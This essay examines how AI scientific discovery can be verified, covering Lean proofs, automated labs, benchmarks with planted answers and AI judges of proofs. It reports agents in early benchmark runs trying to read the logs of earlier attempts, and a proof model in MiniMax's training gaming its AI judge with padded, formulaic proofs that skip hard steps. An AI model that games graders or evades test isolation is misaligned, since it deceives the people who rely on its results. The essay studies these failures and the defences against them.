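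The main barrier has been the effort of writing formal proofs. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) gave a very large "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, as the likely reason why there were few theorems from theoretical computer science in Lean. The following month, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof, so the barrier is evidently much lower for AI systems.

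The Lean version of the Riemann proof is surprisingly short relative to the written version. If a page holds 40 lines, the 250,000 written pages hold 10 million, so the 17 million lines of Lean are at most 1.7 times as long. Most of the length evidently comes from the argument itself rather than from its translation into Lean.

Formalization is also reaching physics. *physics-intern*, a Hugging Face project page, mentions that Joseph Tooby-Smith formalized a result about the stability of a particle physics model and found an error in the published version. Formalization can check the mathematics of a physical theory, but not whether the theory describes the world.

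Automated laboratories can run more experiments, and run them faster, but they don't settle questions quickly if people can't trust the analysis. The A-Lab worked through more than three compounds a day, and chemists then spent far longer arguing about what it had made.

The number of experiments still matters. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) had agents design imaginary alloys by setting 40 values. The agents received noisy measurements and were charged for every experiment after the first 15. When they could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per attempt, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. This difference hardly matters on a computer, but a laboratory that can do one experiment a day would need about five months for 159 experiments and five weeks for 35.

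Robots can therefore bring the speed of testing molecules and materials closer to that of testing devices in a simulator. They help much less with medicines, because most of the delay comes from waiting for results in patients.

### Problems with planted answers

*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* describes a dilemma in training and testing agents on real discovery. An agent may look up the answer to a problem that has already been solved, but there may be no way to tell whether its answer to an unsolved problem is right. One solution is to create an artificial problem with a hidden answer.

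Rowstron and Chadha did this with five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world follows about five laws that don't hold on Earth. An agent experiments with simulated instruments and then submits a theory, and AI graders count how many laws it found. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three.

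A computer can check whether an agent has discovered the right laws, at least when the designers built those laws into the world being studied. The scoring is lenient because each model's result is the best of three runs and wrong laws are not penalized, so a long list of guesses could score well. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, and the designers had to isolate the runs. These worlds are also easier than nature in one respect, since the agent knows that there is a short list of laws to find.

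Public scientific datasets can also supply training tasks, as in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For each dataset, a language model proposes a hypothesis and a program runs a reference analysis. Each task has a hidden chart of the required steps, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and testing its assumptions. In a task with N steps, the agent earns 1/(N + 1) for each step it completes in a valid order and the same amount for submitting the right findings.

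With this method, the designers know which steps lead to the answer, so they can give the graded reward that proofs lack. But an agent that finds a good analysis of a different kind may get no reward. Agents learn to do competent standard analysis, which is useful, but the reference answer comes from an analysis that somebody already knew how to run.

Published papers make risky answer keys for a similar reason. If an agent tries to reproduce a paper, finds a real error and gets a different result, an automatic comparison will mark the agent wrong.

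### Judges for work in ordinary language

Most research produces neither Lean code nor a number, so developers increasingly use language models to judge it, often with a rubric, a list of points that good work should satisfy. PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 items that a judge can mark separately. The original researchers helped write these items, which is possible only once the research exists.

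A good critic can help AI agents solve problems in theoretical physics. In Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), some agents derive results, others test them with programs, and a reviewer tries to refute every claim. On a benchmark of 70 research-level problems, the system raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 17.7% to 31.4%.

One example problem is to calculate how reliable a small quantum circuit is after an error check, as a function F of the noise level p. Working alone, the smaller model Gemini 3 Flash was right in 2 of 40 attempts, and most often answered that F is always 1. Within the system, it succeeded in all 20 runs. The agents use simple tests that can rule out an answer but can't confirm it. One test is that F should be 1 when there is no noise. One wrong answer fails this test because it gives a probability of 25 at that point. The most common wrong answer, F = 1, passes it but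 fails a second test, that F should be about ¼ at maximum noise.

Judges become less reliable when a model trains against them. *MaxProof* describes an early attempt by the AI company MiniMax to train a model to write proofs in ordinary language, with a single AI judge supplying the reward. During training, the share of proofs that got a high score from the judge but a low one from an independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs nearly tripled in length, and the share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At the hardest points, the model would write something like "it can be shown".

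In its next system, MiniMax prioritized avoiding the acceptance of wrong proofs, even if that meant rejecting more correct ones. Simple rules throw out abnormal answers, and another model rewrites the rest in a standard format so that style can't sway the judges. Three differently configured judges then score each proof, and the lowest score counts. The company also trained a model to judge proofs, with 70% of its reward for identifying the errors and 30% for the overall verdict. This weighting makes sense because others can check a specific error, whereas a guessed verdict can be right by luck. With these methods and a search over many candidate proofs, the resulting model passed the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

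Judging errors matter much more for open problems than for contest problems, because nearly all attempts at open problems are wrong. If 1 proof in 1,000 is correct, and a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones, then only about 4% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

| Judging | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
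| One judge | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 0.73 | 0.008 | 99% |
| Three judges that share half of their false acceptances | 0.73 | 10 | 7% |

The numbers of proofs are averages per 1,000 attempts. Adding judges helps a lot if their mistakes are independent, but very little if they aren't. Language models learn from much the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap somewhat. Training a model against all three judges will also push it toward proofs that fool them all.

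Research papers are harder to judge than proofs, and there is less evidence on how well models judge them. In the reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected, one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticized heavily, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight. The stricter reviewers were right to reject the papers, but both papers were bad, so the result doesn't show whether these reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

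Human judges are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Those figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If they had chosen that many at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers, so their agreement was only a third of the way from chance to perfect. A model trained to imitate such decisions would learn a lot of noise.

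Model judges therefore reduce this limit but don't remove it. Even the single judge in the table can filter 1,000 proofs down to about 21, and it usually keeps the correct one if there is one. An expert could then read those 21 proofs, or an agent could try to translate them into Lean. For a new theory, there may not yet be anyone who can do this final check, however short the list.
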